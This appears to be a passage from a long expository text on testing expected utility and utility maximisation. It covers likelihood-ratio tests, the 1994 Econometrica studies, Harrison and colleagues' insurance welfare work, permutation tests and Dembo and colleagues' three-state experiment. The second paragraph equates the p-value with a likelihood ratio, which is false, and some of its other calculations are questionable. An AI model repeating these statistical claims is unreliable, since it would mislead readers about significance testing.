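Suppose a person's 100 choices have a log-likelihood of −52.00 under expected utility and −48.25 under rank-dependent utility with the Prelec function. The statistic is 7.5. With two restrictions, the p-value is exp(−7.5/2) = exp(−3.75), or about 0.023. From the same choices, the researcher rejects expected utility at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

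With two restrictions, the p-value is also the ratio of the two likelihoods. Here the wider model makes the recorded choices about 42 times as probable as expected utility does, and 1/42 is roughly 0.023. A researcher who tests at 5% therefore requires the wider model to make the choices at least 20 times as probable, and one who tests at 1% requires at least 100 times. This strongly favours the null hypothesis, since a person whose choices are 15 times as probable under rank-dependent utility is still classified as an expected-utility maximiser at the 5% level.

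The test may reject expected utility for someone who satisfies all its axioms, because the test also assumes the one-parameter utility function, normally distributed noise and the same μ in every question. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the weighting function may improve the fit by compensating for the error, which can lead to a rejection.

### Two studies from 1994

The November 1994 issue of *Econometrica* contained two studies of whether newer theories of risky choice do better than expected utility after allowing for error. In one, *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Orme and Hey studied people individually. Eighty subjects each answered the same 100 questions twice, about a week apart. Each question offered two lotteries over prizes of £0, £10, £20 and £30, and the experimenters finished by playing out one chosen lottery for real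 money. For each subject, Orme and Hey estimated 11 models of preference, including expected utility and rank-dependent utility, each with normally distributed noise.

Orme and Hey used likelihood-ratio tests where one model contained another, and the Akaike criterion to rank all the models. The criterion subtracts one point from a model's log-likelihood for each parameter. When one model contains another, the criterion ranks the wider one higher if the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds twice the number of extra parameters. This is equivalent to a significance level of about 16% for one extra parameter and 14% for two, so the criterion rejects expected utility more readily than tests at the usual significance levels. Orme and Hey concluded that for many subjects the data did not show that several of the generalisations were better than expected utility. They described behaviour as reasonably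 well modelled by "EU plus noise", and suggested that economists might think about the noise instead of inventing further alternatives.

In a later reanalysis, *Assessing the Forecast Performance of Models of Choice*, Stahl (2017) fitted both theories to each subject's first 50 answers, with a two-parameter weighting function and free utilities for the two middle prizes. He could reject expected utility at the 5% level for 38 of the 80 subjects. If all 80 had been expected-utility maximisers, about four rejections would be expected by chance. Stahl's totals imply an average test statistic of 4.5 per subject, compared with the 2 expected by chance. So the weighting function captures something in this group beyond ordinary error.

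Rank-dependent utility's better fit may not reflect a stable taste. Stahl used the estimates from the first 50 answers to predict the next 50. Over all subjects, the log-likelihood of rank-dependent utility was 180 points higher than that of expected utility on the first half, but 181 points lower on the second. The extra parameters may have fitted noise in the first 50 answers, or the subjects' behaviour may have changed during the session. Stahl simulated subjects with fixed preferences and found that rank-dependent utility still predicted badly at such sample sizes, so changing behaviour is not needed to explain the result. He recommends asking each person at least 200 questions before relying on rank-dependent utility for forecasts.

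The 38 rejections may still have been correct, because Stahl's comparison applied the wider model to everyone, including the 42 subjects for whom the test had kept expected utility. A model that predicts some people's choices better can do worse overall if it overfits the rest. Expected utility also had problems: for 52.5% of subjects, its parameters from the first half failed a test on the second half, although this figure overstates the problem because the test treats the first-half estimates as exact.

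In *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, the other study in the issue, Camerer and Harless (1994) combined 23 data sets with several thousand choices and judged theories by how well they described whole groups. Earlier tests had usually counted the answers that fitted a theory and ignored how the rest departed from it. Camerer and Harless assumed instead that each person has a true pattern of answers that the theory allows, and answers any question wrongly with a fixed probability that is the same for everyone.

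An example in Hey (1999), *Comparing Theories*, shows why the number of departures from the theory matters. Suppose expected utility allows only two patterns of answers to ten questions: left every time or right every time. Someone who answers left once and right nine times fits neither pattern, and neither does someone who alternates, but one mistake would explain the first person's answers, while the second person's would take five. If each person has their own error rate, the best estimates are 10% and 50%, and the log-likelihoods are −3.25 and −6.93. The alternating person's answers are no more probable under the theory than under coin tosses.

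After penalising theories that allow many patterns, Camerer and Harless found that the best choice of theory depended on how much a researcher values simplicity over fit. From simplest to best fitting, the choices were expected value, expected utility, prospect theory (which adds probability weighting and a separate treatment of losses) and "mixed fanning", in which aversion to risk first rises and then falls as the lotteries improve. The ranking depended heavily on the questions. Expected utility fitted better when both lotteries in a pair offered the same set of possible prizes, and poorly when they did not. The prizes differ in Allais's questions, where A offers only $1 million while B can also pay $5 million or nothing.

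The two studies can both be right because they answered different questions. Camerer and Harless looked for one theory to describe a population whose members could have different tastes. Orme and Hey allowed each person to follow a different theory. Hey argues that the choice between these approaches should depend on what an economist wants to predict. Only the individual approach can give a verdict on one agent, and it needs many answers from that agent.

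### Classifying people one by one

Harrison and Swarthout used the individual approach on students at Georgia State University. They gave 100 pairs of lotteries to 177 undergraduates, with net prizes of up to $70, and to 94 business students, with net prizes of up to $750. Following a principle of the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, they varied the trade-off between risk and reward from one set of pairs to the next. In any set that could expose a violation of independence, an expected-utility maximiser with a particular degree of risk aversion is indifferent between the lotteries, so even tiny errors decide the answers. Varying the trade-off ensures that each subject faces at least some questions on which the theory makes a firm prediction.

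For each subject, Harrison and Swarthout found the model with the best log-likelihood and checked whether they could reject expected utility at the 1%, 5% or 10% level. If not, they classified the subject under expected utility. Just over 25% of subjects fell into this group, and most of the others fell under rank-dependent utility, usually with the Prelec function.

*Evaluating the Welfare of Index Insurance* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues, 2017) applied a similar procedure to 76 pairs of lotteries per subject. It tested whether w(p) equals p for each person and, at the 5% level, classified 60% as expected-utility maximisers. *Welfare consequences of the compound risks of index insurance* (Harrison, Martínez-Correa and colleagues, 2025), which gave 202 students 100 pairs each, reports that the same kind of test would classify only 40% as expected-utility maximisers at the 5% level.

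| Analysis | Questions per subject | Wider models | Level | Kept under expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stahl | 50 | One two-parameter weighting function | 5% | 53% |
| Harrison and Swarthout | 100 | Three weighting functions and other theories | 1%, 5%, 10% | Just over 25% |
| Harrison and colleagues, 2017 | 76 | Several weighting functions | 5% | 60% |
| Harrison and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | Probability weighting | 5% | 40% |

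Three of these four figures use the same α but range from 40% to 60%. The subjects, the number of questions and the wider models all differ, so the table cannot show which of these matters most. Each figure describes a whole experiment and does not estimate how many people in general maximise expected utility.

The kind of question may also matter. In some experiments, expected utility did better once the experimenter changed the two lotteries slightly so that each gave every prize at least a small probability. This agrees with what Camerer and Harless found about shared prizes. But in 2017 Harrison and colleagues described the evidence as mixed, because the most favourable results came from hypothetical choices and such a small change did not help expected utility when the stakes were real. Their own 76 lottery pairs include 15 with this adjustment and 15 without.

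### What the label does to advice about insurance

Economists classify people partly to judge whether a financial product is good for them. In *Evaluating the Expected Welfare Gain from Insurance*, Harrison and Ng (2016) calculate the sure amount that a person would value as much as the uninsured risk. They compare it with what the person would have left after paying the premium. If the second amount is larger, the person should buy the insurance, and the difference is the welfare gain. The same method works for rank-dependent utility, but the amounts differ.

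In their experiment, subjects held $20 and faced a 10% chance of losing $15. They decided whether to buy full insurance at each of 24 premiums, from $0.20 to $4.80 in steps of 20 cents. The fair premium was $1.50.

The later study, from 2017, covers index insurance, which pays out when a public measure, such as rainfall, crosses a threshold, so a buyer can suffer a loss and receive nothing, or receive a payment without a loss. Harrison and colleagues use subject 2 to show how much the classification matters. Under expected utility, he has an r of 0.61, a moderate aversion to risk. But the test rejects expected utility for him in favour of the inverse-S function with γ = 0.7. Under that model his utility function is less curved, and he dislikes the risk mainly because he gives too much weight to the chance of a loss.

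A calculation with Harrison and Ng's simpler insurance shows the size of the effect. With r at 0.61 and no probability weighting, the uninsured risk is worth $17.93, so he should pay at most $2.07 for cover. With γ at 0.7 and, for illustration, r at 0.4, the 10% chance of a loss gets a weight of almost 22%, the uninsured risk is worth only $16.06, and he should pay up to $3.94. If he turns down cover at $3, he gains 93 cents on the first account and loses 94 cents on the second. At nine of the 24 premiums, he should buy cover on the second account but not on the first.

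The choice of model also affects how his actual choices are judged. He declined the index insurance in choices 7 and 13, which was right under expected utility but wrong under rank-dependent utility. His decision in choice 17 counts as a gain under both models, but the gain is larger under rank-dependent utility. Both calculations use the same answers to the lottery questions and differ only in which model he is classified under.

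Two people who answered almost identically can get very different advice if their statistics fall on either side of the 5.99 cutoff, since one gets advice based on weighted probabilities and the other does not. Even in a clear case like subject 2, the rank-dependent figure may not measure his welfare. If he overweights losses because he misjudges the odds, an adviser might reasonably correct the mistake rather than treat it as a preference.

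The problem also affects findings about groups. In 2025, Harrison and colleagues found that subjects bought index insurance in 59% of 10,908 decisions, although their estimated preferences implied they should have bought it in only 50%. The researchers conclude that excessive buying causes much of the loss in welfare. They stress that to judge whether a purchase was good, an analyst needs to know why a person is averse to risk as well as how averse.

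### How the verdict depends on the rest of the model

The level of α is only one of the researcher's choices. A made-up pair of questions, a version of the "common ratio" test that also goes back to Allais, shows how much can depend on the noise model:

- a sure $30, or an 80% chance of $40;
- a 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $40.

The second question divides both winning probabilities in the first by four. With the utility of nothing set to zero, this also divides both expected utilities by four, so expected utility requires the agent to prefer the $30 option in both questions or in neither. Suppose someone answers each question 50 times and picks the $30 option 40 times in the first and 29 times in the second.

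With Fechner noise, expected utility fits these answers almost perfectly, so rank-dependent utility is not needed to explain them. Dividing the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, which makes it harder for the agent to tell the options apart. If the model predicts that the agent chooses the $30 option 80% of the time in the first question, it must predict 58% in the second, or 29 times out of 50.

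Another simple noise model makes choices depend on the ratio of the two expected utilities instead of their difference. The ratio is the same in both questions, so expected utility predicts the same percentage in both, and the best-fitting value is 69%. Rank-dependent utility with the inverse-S function can match both observed percentages exactly. The test statistic is 5.75 with one restriction, and the p-value is about 0.016. The researcher would reject expected utility at the 5% level, even though it fitted the same answers perfectly under Fechner noise.

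The result also depends on the weighting function. If the researcher keeps the ratio model but uses the power function, the statistic drops to zero. The ratio of the winning probabilities is 1.25 in both questions, and a power function raises both ratios to the same power, so it cannot separate the two questions any better than expected utility can. The researcher would keep expected utility and might wrongly infer that the person does not weight probabilities.

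More data of the right kind can sometimes settle which noise model to use. If the person had chosen the $30 option in 80% of the first questions and 30% of the second, expected utility with Fechner noise could not have explained the choices, however large the noise, because under the theory one percentage cannot be above 50% while the other is below it. But the evidence on noise is often unclear. Wilcox found that his rescaling gave the best fit and the best forecasts on Orme and Hey's data. Stahl, who estimated each subject separately from the first 100 questions, found that expected utility fitted slightly worse with the rescaling than without it. Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, studied the same problem because the two 1994 studies had assumed different kinds of error.

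Both kinds of noise model have difficulty with dominated options. A fixed error rate implies that people choose an obviously worse lottery as often as they make any other mistake, and Fechner noise implies that they choose a dominated lottery nearly half the time if it is only slightly worse. Subjects in earlier experiments had almost never picked a dominated option, so Hey left such options out of his own paired choices. Yet when he asked participants at an economics congress to rank 11 lotteries, he saw surprisingly many violations of dominance. People seem to avoid dominated options when they notice them, so the amount of noise depends on how the experimenter presents the question.

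Researchers also disagree about weighting functions. The Prelec function was the most common winner among Harrison and Swarthout's subjects, but Stahl dropped it because it fitted Orme and Hey's data much worse than the others he tried. Trying several functions and keeping the best makes it easier to reject expected utility than the stated α suggests. Three independent tests at 5% would have a 14% chance of rejecting expected utility at least once for someone who truly maximises it. Tests on the same answers are not independent, so the real figure is between 5% and 14%. With ten rival models, the upper figure is 40%. A researcher can correct for this by using a stricter level for each test or by choosing one rival in advance.

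Adding models to the comparison can also increase the share of people classified under expected utility, if one of the added models is a looser version of the theory. In 2017, Harrison and colleagues dropped the condition that only final probabilities matter, so an agent could have one r for simple lotteries and another for two-stage ones. An even larger share of subjects was then classified under expected utility, though this looser version is not von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory. Subject 116 was reclassified from rank-dependent utility to the looser theory. Two of his refusals of insurance, previously counted as mistakes, were now counted as correct, and the share of the possible welfare gain that he achieved rose from 56% to 67%.

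The payment method adds another assumption. Experimenters usually pay for one question drawn at random, which makes the whole session a large compound lottery. An expected-utility maximiser can answer each question as if it were the only one, but someone who violates independence may not do so. To estimate rank-dependent utility, researchers must therefore assume that independence holds for the payment scheme but fails within each pair of lotteries. Harrison and Swarthout accept this assumption with some embarrassment, and cite their own evidence that the payment method changes estimates of rank-dependent utility but not those of expected utility. Asking each person only one question would avoid the problem, but one answer is far too little to fit a model to an individual.

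## Turning a score into a significance test

To give an efficiency score an error rate, the researcher first has to specify what kind of agent might produce it by chance. Economists have used two kinds. The first maximises utility but makes errors of a certain size. Rationality is then the null hypothesis, and the subject fails only if their violations are too large for such errors to explain. The second chooses at random, which makes random behaviour the null hypothesis, and the subject passes only if their score is higher than chance would explain.

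### Rationality as the null hypothesis

In 1985 Varian and, separately, Larry Epstein and Adonis Yatchew published tests that assume the consumer maximises utility perfectly and the researcher measures purchases with normally distributed error. To use them, the researcher must know or guess the standard deviation of that error. *Are consumers rational?* adds that these tests assume the same standard deviation for every good, so measuring milk in pints instead of litres can change the verdict.

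Echenique and colleagues constructed a test of this kind for expected utility. Its statistic is minimal e, their measure of price distortion. The null hypothesis is that the agent maximises expected utility with a concave utility function but misperceives each price by a random factor whose logarithm is normally distributed. If the null hypothesis is true, the agent's actual misperceptions are one set of distortions that makes every choice optimal. Minimal e is the smallest distortion that can do this, so it cannot exceed the largest one the agent experienced.

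The researcher finds the level that the largest distortion in a session would exceed with probability α under the assumed errors, and rejects expected utility if minimal e is above that level. An agent who satisfies the null hypothesis fails the test with probability at most α. The true probability is usually lower than α, because minimal e is usually smaller than the largest actual distortion.

The verdict depends heavily on the assumed size of the errors. The table illustrates this with cutoffs for minimal e in a session of 25 choices with two states and independent errors. The typical misjudgement is one standard deviation of the error in a log relative price, converted to a factor.

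| Typical misjudgement of a relative price | α = 10% | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.03 |
| By a factor of 1.49 | 2.14 | 2.43 | 3.12 |
| By a factor of 1.65 | 3.18 | 3.67 | 4.87 |

A subject with a minimal e of 2.73, the median in the Dutch experiment, fails at all three levels if the typical misjudgement is 1.22 and passes at all three if it is 1.65. If it is 1.49, the subject fails at the 5% level but passes at the 1% level.

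If the assumed errors are large enough, every agent passes the test. Suppose the odds are equal and no budget makes one payoff more than four times as expensive as the other. An agent who saw the two prices as equal would be distorting them by a factor of at most 4, and if the agent were also indifferent to risk, any choice would be optimal for them. Minimal e therefore cannot exceed 3. With a typical misjudgement of 1.49 and an α of 1%, the cutoff is 3.12, so even an agent who chose at random would pass.

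Echenique and colleagues limit the researcher's freedom by requiring that an agent could plausibly confuse the misperceived prices with the true ones. They imagine the agent testing whether a set of prices has the variance of the true prices or the larger variance of the misperceived ones. The agent could wrongly detect extra variance or fail to detect it. The probabilities of these two mistakes add up to 1 for someone who guesses, so the closer the total is to 1, the harder the two sets of prices are to tell apart.

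With a total of 0.7, the test rejects expected utility for between 5% and 30% of the Dutch subjects, depending on how the total divides between the two mistakes. The highest rejection rates in the two American experiments are 11% and 21%. A lower total implies larger errors and so fewer rejections. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that the results are very sensitive to this assumption, and conclude that under the test, misperceived prices would account for most subjects' inconsistency. This standard is lenient, because the median subject's misjudgements would have to be large.

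### Random choice as the null hypothesis

In 1987 the economist Stephen Bronars proposed a way to measure how demanding a set of budgets is. The researcher simulates many choosers who pick a random point on each budget line, then calculates the share who violate GARP. This share is the test's power against random choice.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the prices are (1, 2) in one choice and (2, 1) in the other. The two choices violate GARP only if both bundles contain more of the expensive payoff than of the cheaper one. Someone who picks a point uniformly along each budget line chooses such a bundle a third of the time, so the test detects this chooser with a probability of only 1/9, or 11%. If the chooser faces each budget ten times, the probability rises to 97%.

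Bronars's figure describes the budgets, not any person's choices, but researchers have used it to set cutoffs. According to *Are consumers rational?*, Choi and colleagues adopted a cutoff of 0.90 in 2007 because most of their simulated choosers scored below it. Other researchers subtract the pass rate of simulated choosers from that of real subjects. If 80% of subjects and 15% of simulated choosers pass, the difference is 0.65. A difference near zero means the subjects did no better than chance.

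Different ways of choosing at random give different results. If the simulated chooser picks the first payoff's share of the total payoff uniformly, instead of a point on the line, it favours the more expensive payoff half the time. The power in the two-choice example is then 25% instead of 11%. A real person who chose without thinking might follow neither pattern.

### Shuffling a person's own choices

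The permutation test in *Are consumers rational?* avoids this problem by building the random chooser from the person's own record. The researcher takes the proportions of goods in each chosen bundle and shuffles them among the budgets. The researcher then scales each shuffled bundle to cost exactly its new budget and calculates the efficiency score of the shuffled record. The p-value is the share of all arrangements, including the real one, that score at least as high as the real one.

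Suppose an agent picks (5, 2.5) at prices (1, 2) and (2.5, 5) at prices (2, 1), which gives a score of 1. Swapping the proportions gives (2, 4) at the first prices and (4, 2) at the second. These choices form a cycle and score 0.8. Only the original arrangement, one of the two, reaches the real score, so the p-value is 0.5. The lowest possible p-value is 0.5 with two choices, 1/24 with four and 1/120 with five, so an agent needs at least four choices to pass at the 5% level and at least five to pass at the 1% level.

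If the person picks proportions without regard to prices, every arrangement is equally likely, and the real score will be among the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This is true for any number of choices and any proportions the person favours, so the researcher doesn't need to assume a size of error or a particular distribution.

*Are consumers rational?* gives an artificial example of nine choices with a score of 0.984. Of the 362,880 possible arrangements, 2.49% score at least as high, so the researcher can reject random behaviour at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. With 50 choices there are more than 3 × 10⁶⁴ arrangements, too many to score, so the computer samples 10,000 of them.

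"Random" here means only that the proportions do not depend on the budget. For example, a household might toss a coin each week to decide whether Ann or Bob does the shopping. Ann always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, and Bob always buys one unit of cereal for every two of milk. The household counts as random, even though Ann and Bob both have stable tastes.

The same problem arises with risk. Someone so cautious that they always choose equal payoffs uses the same proportions every time. Every shuffle then reproduces the real record, so the p-value is 1, even though the choices fit expected utility exactly. The theorems behind the test exclude people who would keep to fixed proportions at any prices, but we cannot tell from a finite record whether a person is one of them.

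### Results for donors and shoppers

*Are consumers rational?* applies the test to two kinds of data. The first is from an experiment on generosity, in which subjects made 50 choices about how much money to keep and give away, at varying rates of exchange. The second records the food purchases of 494 American consumers between 1991 and 1993, grouped into at most 26 four-week periods. The table shows the percentage of people for whom the test rejects random behaviour, and who therefore pass as approximate utility maximisers.

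| Data | α = 10% | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to one other person (76 subjects) | 88 | 82 | 72 |
| Choices involving two other people (65 subjects) | 94 | 92 | 83 |
| Food purchases | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Food purchases, quasilinear utility | 49 | 39 | 24 |

The shoppers' median efficiency score is 0.97. More than half of them would pass a fixed cutoff of 0.95, but only 30% pass the permutation test at the 5% level. For many shoppers, the shuffled baskets also score highly, so a high score is weak evidence that they maximise anything.

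The last row is for quasilinear utility, a narrower theory in which total utility is the utility of the goods plus the money left over, so an extra dollar is always worth the same. The median score is 0.84, but more shoppers pass than under the wider theory because shuffled baskets score even lower. This could not happen with a fixed cutoff, because the wider theory always scores at least as high. When the null hypothesis is random choice, someone can pass the narrow theory and fail the wide one. Someone could likewise pass the test for expected utility and fail the one for general utility maximisation.

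### An experiment where one choice in twenty decides

Castillo and Freer (2022), in *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences*, used a similar null hypothesis in an experiment on paid work. Sixty-five undergraduates at Texas A&M University chose from 20 menus, each offering ten contracts. A contract specified a number of tasks, from one to ten, and a payment of between $3 and about $27. The task was to type in tables from the Peruvian census of 1876. The choice from one randomly drawn menu was binding.

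Castillo and Freer scored subjects by the largest share of their choices that a single utility function could explain. To set the cutoffs, they simulated 400,000 subjects who chose from each menu with the same frequencies as the real subjects. At the 10% and 5% levels the cutoff was 0.70, and 77% of the real subjects passed the basic test of utility maximisation. At the 1% level the cutoff was 0.75, and 51% passed.

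With 20 choices, the score can change only in steps of 0.05. The 10% and 5% levels therefore share a cutoff, and the 17 subjects who pass at 5% but not at 1% all have the same score. Each would have passed at 1% with one more consistent choice. The pass rates are also subject to sampling uncertainty, with 95% confidence intervals of 65% to 87% at the 5% level and 38% to 63% at the 1% level.

The contracts involved no risk, so the experiment tested utility maximisation but not expected utility. But its method for testing narrower theories could be applied to expected utility. To test for quasilinear utility, Castillo and Freer compared the real subjects only with simulated ones who had passed the basic test. At the 5% level, 43 of the 50 real subjects who had passed the basic test also passed this one. A researcher testing expected utility could compare subjects with random choosers who respect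 dominance, as Polisson and colleagues did in their simulations. Even then, an agent with mild probability weighting might pass, because their choices could fit expected utility much better than a random chooser's.

Whether people who never vary their choices pass the test also depends on the simulated chooser. Eleven of the 65 subjects picked the same number of tasks from every menu. A utility function can always explain such choices, so these subjects had a perfect score and passed at every significance level. By contrast, a person who chooses equal payoffs from every budget fails the permutation test.

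### What a lower α does

The p-value is about 0.023 for the person in the earlier likelihood-ratio example and 0.0249 for the record of nine choices. At the 5% level, the person in the earlier example fails as an expected-utility maximiser, and the person who made the nine choices passes as a utility maximiser. Both verdicts reverse at the 1% level.

Lowering α has opposite effects under the two null hypotheses because it limits a different mistake in each case. When rationality is the null hypothesis, α is the probability of failing an agent who maximises utility with errors of the assumed kind, so lowering it lets more people pass, including more who do not maximise anything. When random behaviour is the null hypothesis, α is the probability of passing a random chooser, so lowering it lets fewer people pass, including fewer who do maximise utility. A statement that some percentage of subjects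 are rational "at the 5% level" therefore means little unless it names the null hypothesis.

Varian criticised conventional tests for rejecting even trivial departures once there is enough data. The permutation test has the opposite weakness. *Are consumers rational?* proves that, if prices vary enough, the probability of passing approaches 1 for any approximate utility maximiser as the number of choices grows. This holds for agents who waste up to half of their budget as well as those who waste 1%. With a long record, a pass shows that the agent responds to prices somewhat consistently, but the researcher still needs the efficiency score to judge how consistently.

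### How many choices a test needs

With short records, the permutation test fails to detect almost all of the agents it should. *Are consumers rational?* reports simulations of agents whose choices satisfy GARP once every budget shrinks to 99%, 95% or 90% of its size. The table shows the percentage of these agents that the test detected when there were two goods.

| Choices | 99%: α = 5% | α = 1% | 95%: α = 5% | α = 1% | 90%: α = 5% | α = 1% |
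|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 22 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 10 | 63 | 14 | 44 | 3 | 39 | 3 |
| 14 | 100 | 81 | 90 | 53 | 75 | 24 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 80 |

After ten choices, moving from the 5% level to the 1% level reduces the chance of recognising a nearly perfect maximiser from 63% to 14%. After 20 choices, the move doesn't affect that chance. Power also rises with the number of goods. At the 5% level, with eight goods instead of two, ten choices are enough to recognise almost every agent at the 99% standard.

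These figures give the probability of recognising a maximiser. When rationality is the null hypothesis, power is the probability of detecting an agent who does not maximise utility. An agent can fail to maximise in endless ways, so *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis* (Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti, 2026) uses a broad alternative hypothesis. It covers every smooth rule of choice that differs from all utility-maximising rules by more than a stated margin. A rule is smooth if purchases change by at most a fixed multiple of any change in prices or income.

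In this framework the agent follows the rule without error, and chance enters only through the prices the researcher draws. A maximiser therefore never fails the test, so the significance level is zero. Power is the probability that the test, at the drawn prices, rejects an agent who departs from utility maximisation by more than the margin. In practice, a maximiser who makes even one mistake could still fail.

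Gauthier and colleagues calculate power using statistical learning theory, which studies how accurately one can infer a rule from examples. If two smooth rules agree at many randomly drawn prices, they must also be close at most other prices. So if the agent's rule is far from every utility-maximising rule, no smooth utility-maximising rule will fit a large enough record of choices. Given any two of the number of choices, the power and the margin, the researcher can bound the third.

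As a simplified example, suppose the agent has $2 to spend, the two prices always add up to 2, and the first price is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose also that changing the first price by 0.1 never changes the amount of the first payoff the agent buys by more than 10 cents. Once the researcher has seen a choice in each of ten equal intervals of the price range, every possible price is within 0.1 of an observed one, so two rules that agree on the record can differ by at most 20 cents at any price.

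With 51 random prices, the probability of filling all ten intervals is at least 95%. So 51 choices give at least 95% power against any smooth rule that differs from every smooth utility-maximising rule by more than 20 cents at some price. To detect differences of more than 10 cents with the same power, the researcher needs 20 intervals and 117 choices. If two prices varied independently, filling a ten-by-ten grid with the same probability would take 757 choices.

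Gauthier and colleagues average departures over the drawn prices instead of using the departure at the worst price, but their bounds also require the researcher to know how strongly purchases can respond to prices. They describe their theorems as mainly existence results because this may be hard to determine. In their simulations, tests on records of the usual length differed widely in power across theories, which may help explain why researchers rarely reject some of them.

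## An experiment that separates the axioms person by person

A person may score low for expected utility because they lack a consistent ranking, choose dominated options or violate only independence. Dembo and colleagues designed the experiment in *Ever Since Allais* to distinguish these cases for each subject, which the score alone cannot do. They published the study in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2026, after working papers in 2021 and 2025.

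The subjects were 168 undergraduates at UC Berkeley and UCLA. In each of 50 rounds, they divided a budget among three accounts by clicking on a point in a three-dimensional graph. Each account paid out in one of three equally likely states, and the prices varied from round to round. At the end, the computer drew one round and one account, and the subject received 50 cents for each token in that account, plus $5 for taking part.

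Each subject has three efficiency scores: a general score for fitting any increasing utility function, a dominance score for fitting one that respects dominance, and an expected-utility score. The last comes from the grid method, so liking risk does not lower it. Each theory is a special case of the one before, so the scores can only stay level or fall in that order. The dominance gap is 1 minus the dominance score, and the expected-utility gap is the dominance score minus the expected-utility score. Someone who violates only independence and makes no mistakes has a dominance gap of zero.

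### What a third state adds

With two equally likely states, probability weighting is hard to distinguish from ordinary risk aversion. In the 2021 version, Dembo and colleagues simulated agents with logarithmic utility and the inverse-S weighting function, with γ at 0.5. With two states, such an agent gives the lower payoff a weight of about 0.65 and the higher one 0.35, so it chooses much like an expected-utility maximiser who is more averse to risk. With three states, the weights are about 0.58, 0.12 and 0.30 from the lowest payoff to the highest, and the low weight on the middle payoff makes it much harder to find a utility function that produces similar choices. All the simulated agents had expected-utility scores above 0.95 with two states, and none did with three.

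Two choices can be enough to rule out expected utility when there are three states. In an example from the 2021 appendix, an agent picks (1, 2, 2) at prices (3, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 2) at prices (1, 1, 1).

- In the first choice, (1, 1, 3) would have cost 8 instead of 9. Expected utility therefore requires 2u(2) > u(1) + u(3).
- In the second, (2, 2, 2) would have cost the same. Expected utility therefore requires u(1) + u(3) ≥ 2u(2), which contradicts the first condition.

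Both choices respect dominance. A rank-dependent agent can satisfy both comparisons if it gives the middle payoff more weight than the lowest.

The third state also lets the experiment separate choices that contradict each other in pairs from choices that are inconsistent only as a longer cycle. Suppose an agent picks (10, 0, 0) at prices (2, 1, 3), (0, 10, 0) at prices (3, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 10) at prices (1, 3, 2). Each bundle costs 20 when the agent picks it. The first choice reveals a preference for (10, 0, 0) over (0, 10, 0), the second for (0, 10, 0) over (0, 0, 10), and the third for (0, 0, 10) over (10, 0, 0). The three choices form a cycle, but no two of them contradict each other. With only two states, every cycle contains a pair of choices that conflict directly.

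Some theories, such as regret theory, allow preferences to run in a circle. They can explain a cycle of three, but not a direct conflict between two choices. Of the 168 subjects, 27 satisfied GARP exactly, and each of the other 141 had at least one direct conflict. Some of these conflicts may have been slips. For all but four subjects, though, the efficiency level that allowed enough error to remove the direct conflicts also removed every longer cycle, leaving no cycles for these theories to explain.

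To check how demanding the design was, Dembo and colleagues simulated 1,000 people who chose at random from 50 budgets, but only in ways that fitted a dominance-respecting utility function exactly. With three states, just over 20% of them had an expected-utility score above 0.9. With two states, more than 80% did, so at that cutoff a two-state experiment can hardly distinguish expected utility from respect for dominance alone. In Polisson and colleagues' two-state simulation the figure was much lower, at 13%, probably because their random choosers had to respect dominance only at the 0.90 level. Someone who barely reaches 0.90 for dominance will fail expected utility if their expected-utility score is even slightly lower.

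### The scores

The table shows the percentage of subjects who passed each cutoff.

| Score | Any utility function | Respects dominance | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.90 | 76.8 | 48.2 | 36.9 |
| Above 0.95 | 63.1 | 28.0 | 16.1 |
| Exactly 1 | 16.1 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody fits the two narrower theories exactly, since one dominated choice in 50 is enough to prevent it.

At the 0.95 cutoff, 72% of subjects fail the dominance test, while only 12% pass it but fail expected utility. Dembo and colleagues emphasise this six-to-one ratio. At the other cutoffs they report, the ratio is between three and six. The dominance gap averages 0.125 and the expected-utility gap averages 0.023. For 65 subjects, the expected-utility gap is zero.

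But the same figures can be read as more favourable to alternatives to expected utility. Theories such as rank-dependent utility apply only to people who respect dominance. Of the 47 subjects who do so at 0.95, 20 (43%) fail expected utility, compared with 19 of 81 (23%) at 0.90. The 2021 version also analyses 956 subjects from two-state experiments, where the corresponding shares are only about 7% and 2%. The more powerful design therefore leaves more for these theories to explain, although only among a minority of subjects.

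Individual subjects chose very differently. One nearly always chose equal payoffs, as an extremely risk-averse person would, and another put almost everything into the cheapest account, as someone indifferent to risk would. A third subject spent about the same amount on each account, which fits expected utility with a logarithmic utility function. A fourth subject often equalised two of the three payoffs even though their prices differed, which respects dominance but violates expected utility. Rank-dependent utility could explain this pattern. A fifth subject often bought more of an expensive payoff than of a cheaper one, which doesn't fit any theory that respects dominance.

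### The test for each subject

The dominance gap was larger than the expected-utility gap for 143 subjects, or 85.1%. To test whether this difference was statistically significant, Dembo and colleagues used the following procedure for each person:

1. Draw 25 of the 50 choices at random, and calculate the dominance and expected-utility scores for this half-sample. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Average each score over the 1,000 half-samples, and subtract the expected-utility gap from the dominance gap.
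3. Draw 1,000 pairs of scores from the original 1,000, with replacement, and calculate the difference between the gaps again. Repeat this a million times. This step is called a bootstrap.
4. Use the spread of the million results as the standard error, and test the null hypothesis that the two gaps are equal.

Across all subjects, the half-sample scores averaged 0.908 for dominance and 0.888 for expected utility. The dominance gap (1 minus the dominance score) was therefore 0.092, and the expected-utility gap (the dominance score minus the expected-utility score) was 0.020, a difference of 0.072. The difference was positive and significant at the 1% level for 142 subjects, or 84.5%. The share was 70.2% in a stricter test of whether the dominance gap is more than twice the expected-utility gap.

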